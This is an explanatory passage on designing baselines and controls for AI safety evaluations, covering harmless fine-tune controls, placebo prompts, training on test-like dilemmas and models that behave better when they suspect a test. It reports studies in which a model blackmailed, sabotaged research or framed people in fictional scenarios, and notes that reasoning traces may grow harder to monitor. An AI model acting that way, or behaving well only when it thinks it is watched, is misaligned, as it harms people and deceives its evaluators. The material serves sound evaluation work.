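Even an up-to-date baseline can differ from a mitigated model in more than the mitigation. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Suppose the untouched model complies with 50% of harmful requests, a model fine-tuned on harmless text with 58%, and a model fine-tuned on safety examples with 47%. The safety fine-tune's compliance rate is 3 points lower than the untouched model's and 11 points lower than the harmless fine-tune's.

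Both figures are correct. The 3-point figure is relevant to a team that would otherwise release the untouched model, while the 11-point figure is relevant if the team has to fine-tune anyway, perhaps to teach the model a new task, or wants to know whether the safety examples work.

Sometimes the untouched model can't serve as the control. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from a model that had not yet learned to chat. They trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. Their baseline got the same chat training without the stories, so that both models could take the tests. This design removes the effect of the chat training from the comparison. Separating the effect of the stories' content from the effect of 14 million extra tokens would require another control, trained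 on the same amount of neutral text.

The team can fix this problem by keeping the original baseline and adding a harmless fine-tune as a second control. All nine mitigations can share that control if they are fine-tunes with the same amount of data and the same settings. Testing then takes 11 passes through the items instead of ten. The team also has to train one more model, or several if it wants to average out training noise. If the nine mitigations use three different training recipes, the team needs three harmless fine-tunes and 13 passes, which is still fewer than the 18 passes for nine separate baselines.

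Prompts can need matched controls too. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether coding assistants lose their usual neutral style during long sessions. They gave 23 models the record of a real session and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model preferred. Their control was meaningless filler text of the same length and structure rather than a fresh chat, because a long prompt can change a model's answers whatever it contains. On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like style, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

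In further controls, shuffled text from the real session and text from unrelated sessions had effects of similar size, so that session's particular history was probably not the cause. Ding and colleagues also tested a remedy, a short exchange that reminds the model of its role and demonstrates the intended style. It worked on nearly all the models they measured, but placebo controls suggested that it worked by generically resetting the style. A team with nine safety prompts could check for this by adding one shared placebo prompt of similar length.

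A test tailored to one mitigation also needs its own baseline results, because the shared baseline has never answered its items.

### Training on cases like the test

Adding a control doesn't help when a mitigation has trained the model on examples similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues examined this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate to 15%. With better-written responses, in which the assistant discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

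The second version does very well in the usual comparison with a baseline, but Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations. A different training set, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, did as well on the original test with only 3 million tokens and did better on the audit, so the original test could not distinguish a broad improvement from a narrow one.

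The error bars do not reveal this problem, because they measure how the result would vary with other items of the same kind, and the narrow mitigation does work on those. Repeating or enlarging the baseline run would not help either, because the baseline's score is already correct. For this comparison, the team has to use a different test that resembles none of the training data, and run the baseline on it too.

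All the mitigations can share that new baseline run. If only two of the nine were trained on cases like the test, the team can start by running those two and the baseline on the new items, which takes three passes. Ranking all nine fairly takes ten passes, including the baseline, because scores on the old and new items are not comparable. The team should also keep the new items out of later training data, or the next round of mitigations will have the same problem.

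### Suspicion of being tested

A model may behave better when it reasons that it might be in a test. If a mitigation changes how often the model reasons this way, the mitigation's measured effect may not carry over to ordinary use.

Suppose a model complies with 20% of the harmful requests it classifies as likely tests and 60% of the rest. The baseline classifies a quarter of the evaluation requests as likely tests, so its overall compliance is 50%. A new safety prompt raises that share to half by making the requests look more like tests, but has no other effect. Measured compliance falls to 40%. In ordinary use, if neither version classified any requests as likely tests, both would comply 60% of the time.

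A team can look for this by recording how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test in each arm. In the example, it would find the same 20% and 60% in both arms, and only the frequency of suspicion would differ. Keeping only the answers without suspicion can't fully correct the comparison, because the mitigation may have changed which requests arouse suspicion, so the remaining requests would differ between the arms. A model may also react to signs of a test without mentioning them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so written reasoning may become less dependable.

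If the models in both arms suspect a test equally often, and almost every time, the comparison may be fair, but we learn little from it about how the mitigation works when the model suspects nothing. More baseline answers would only measure the same artificial situation more precisely. It is better to replace the items with more realistic ones, such as tasks modelled closely on real use, and to check that suspicion is rare in every arm. The old baseline results can't be compared with results on the new items, but one new baseline run can again serve all nine mitigations.
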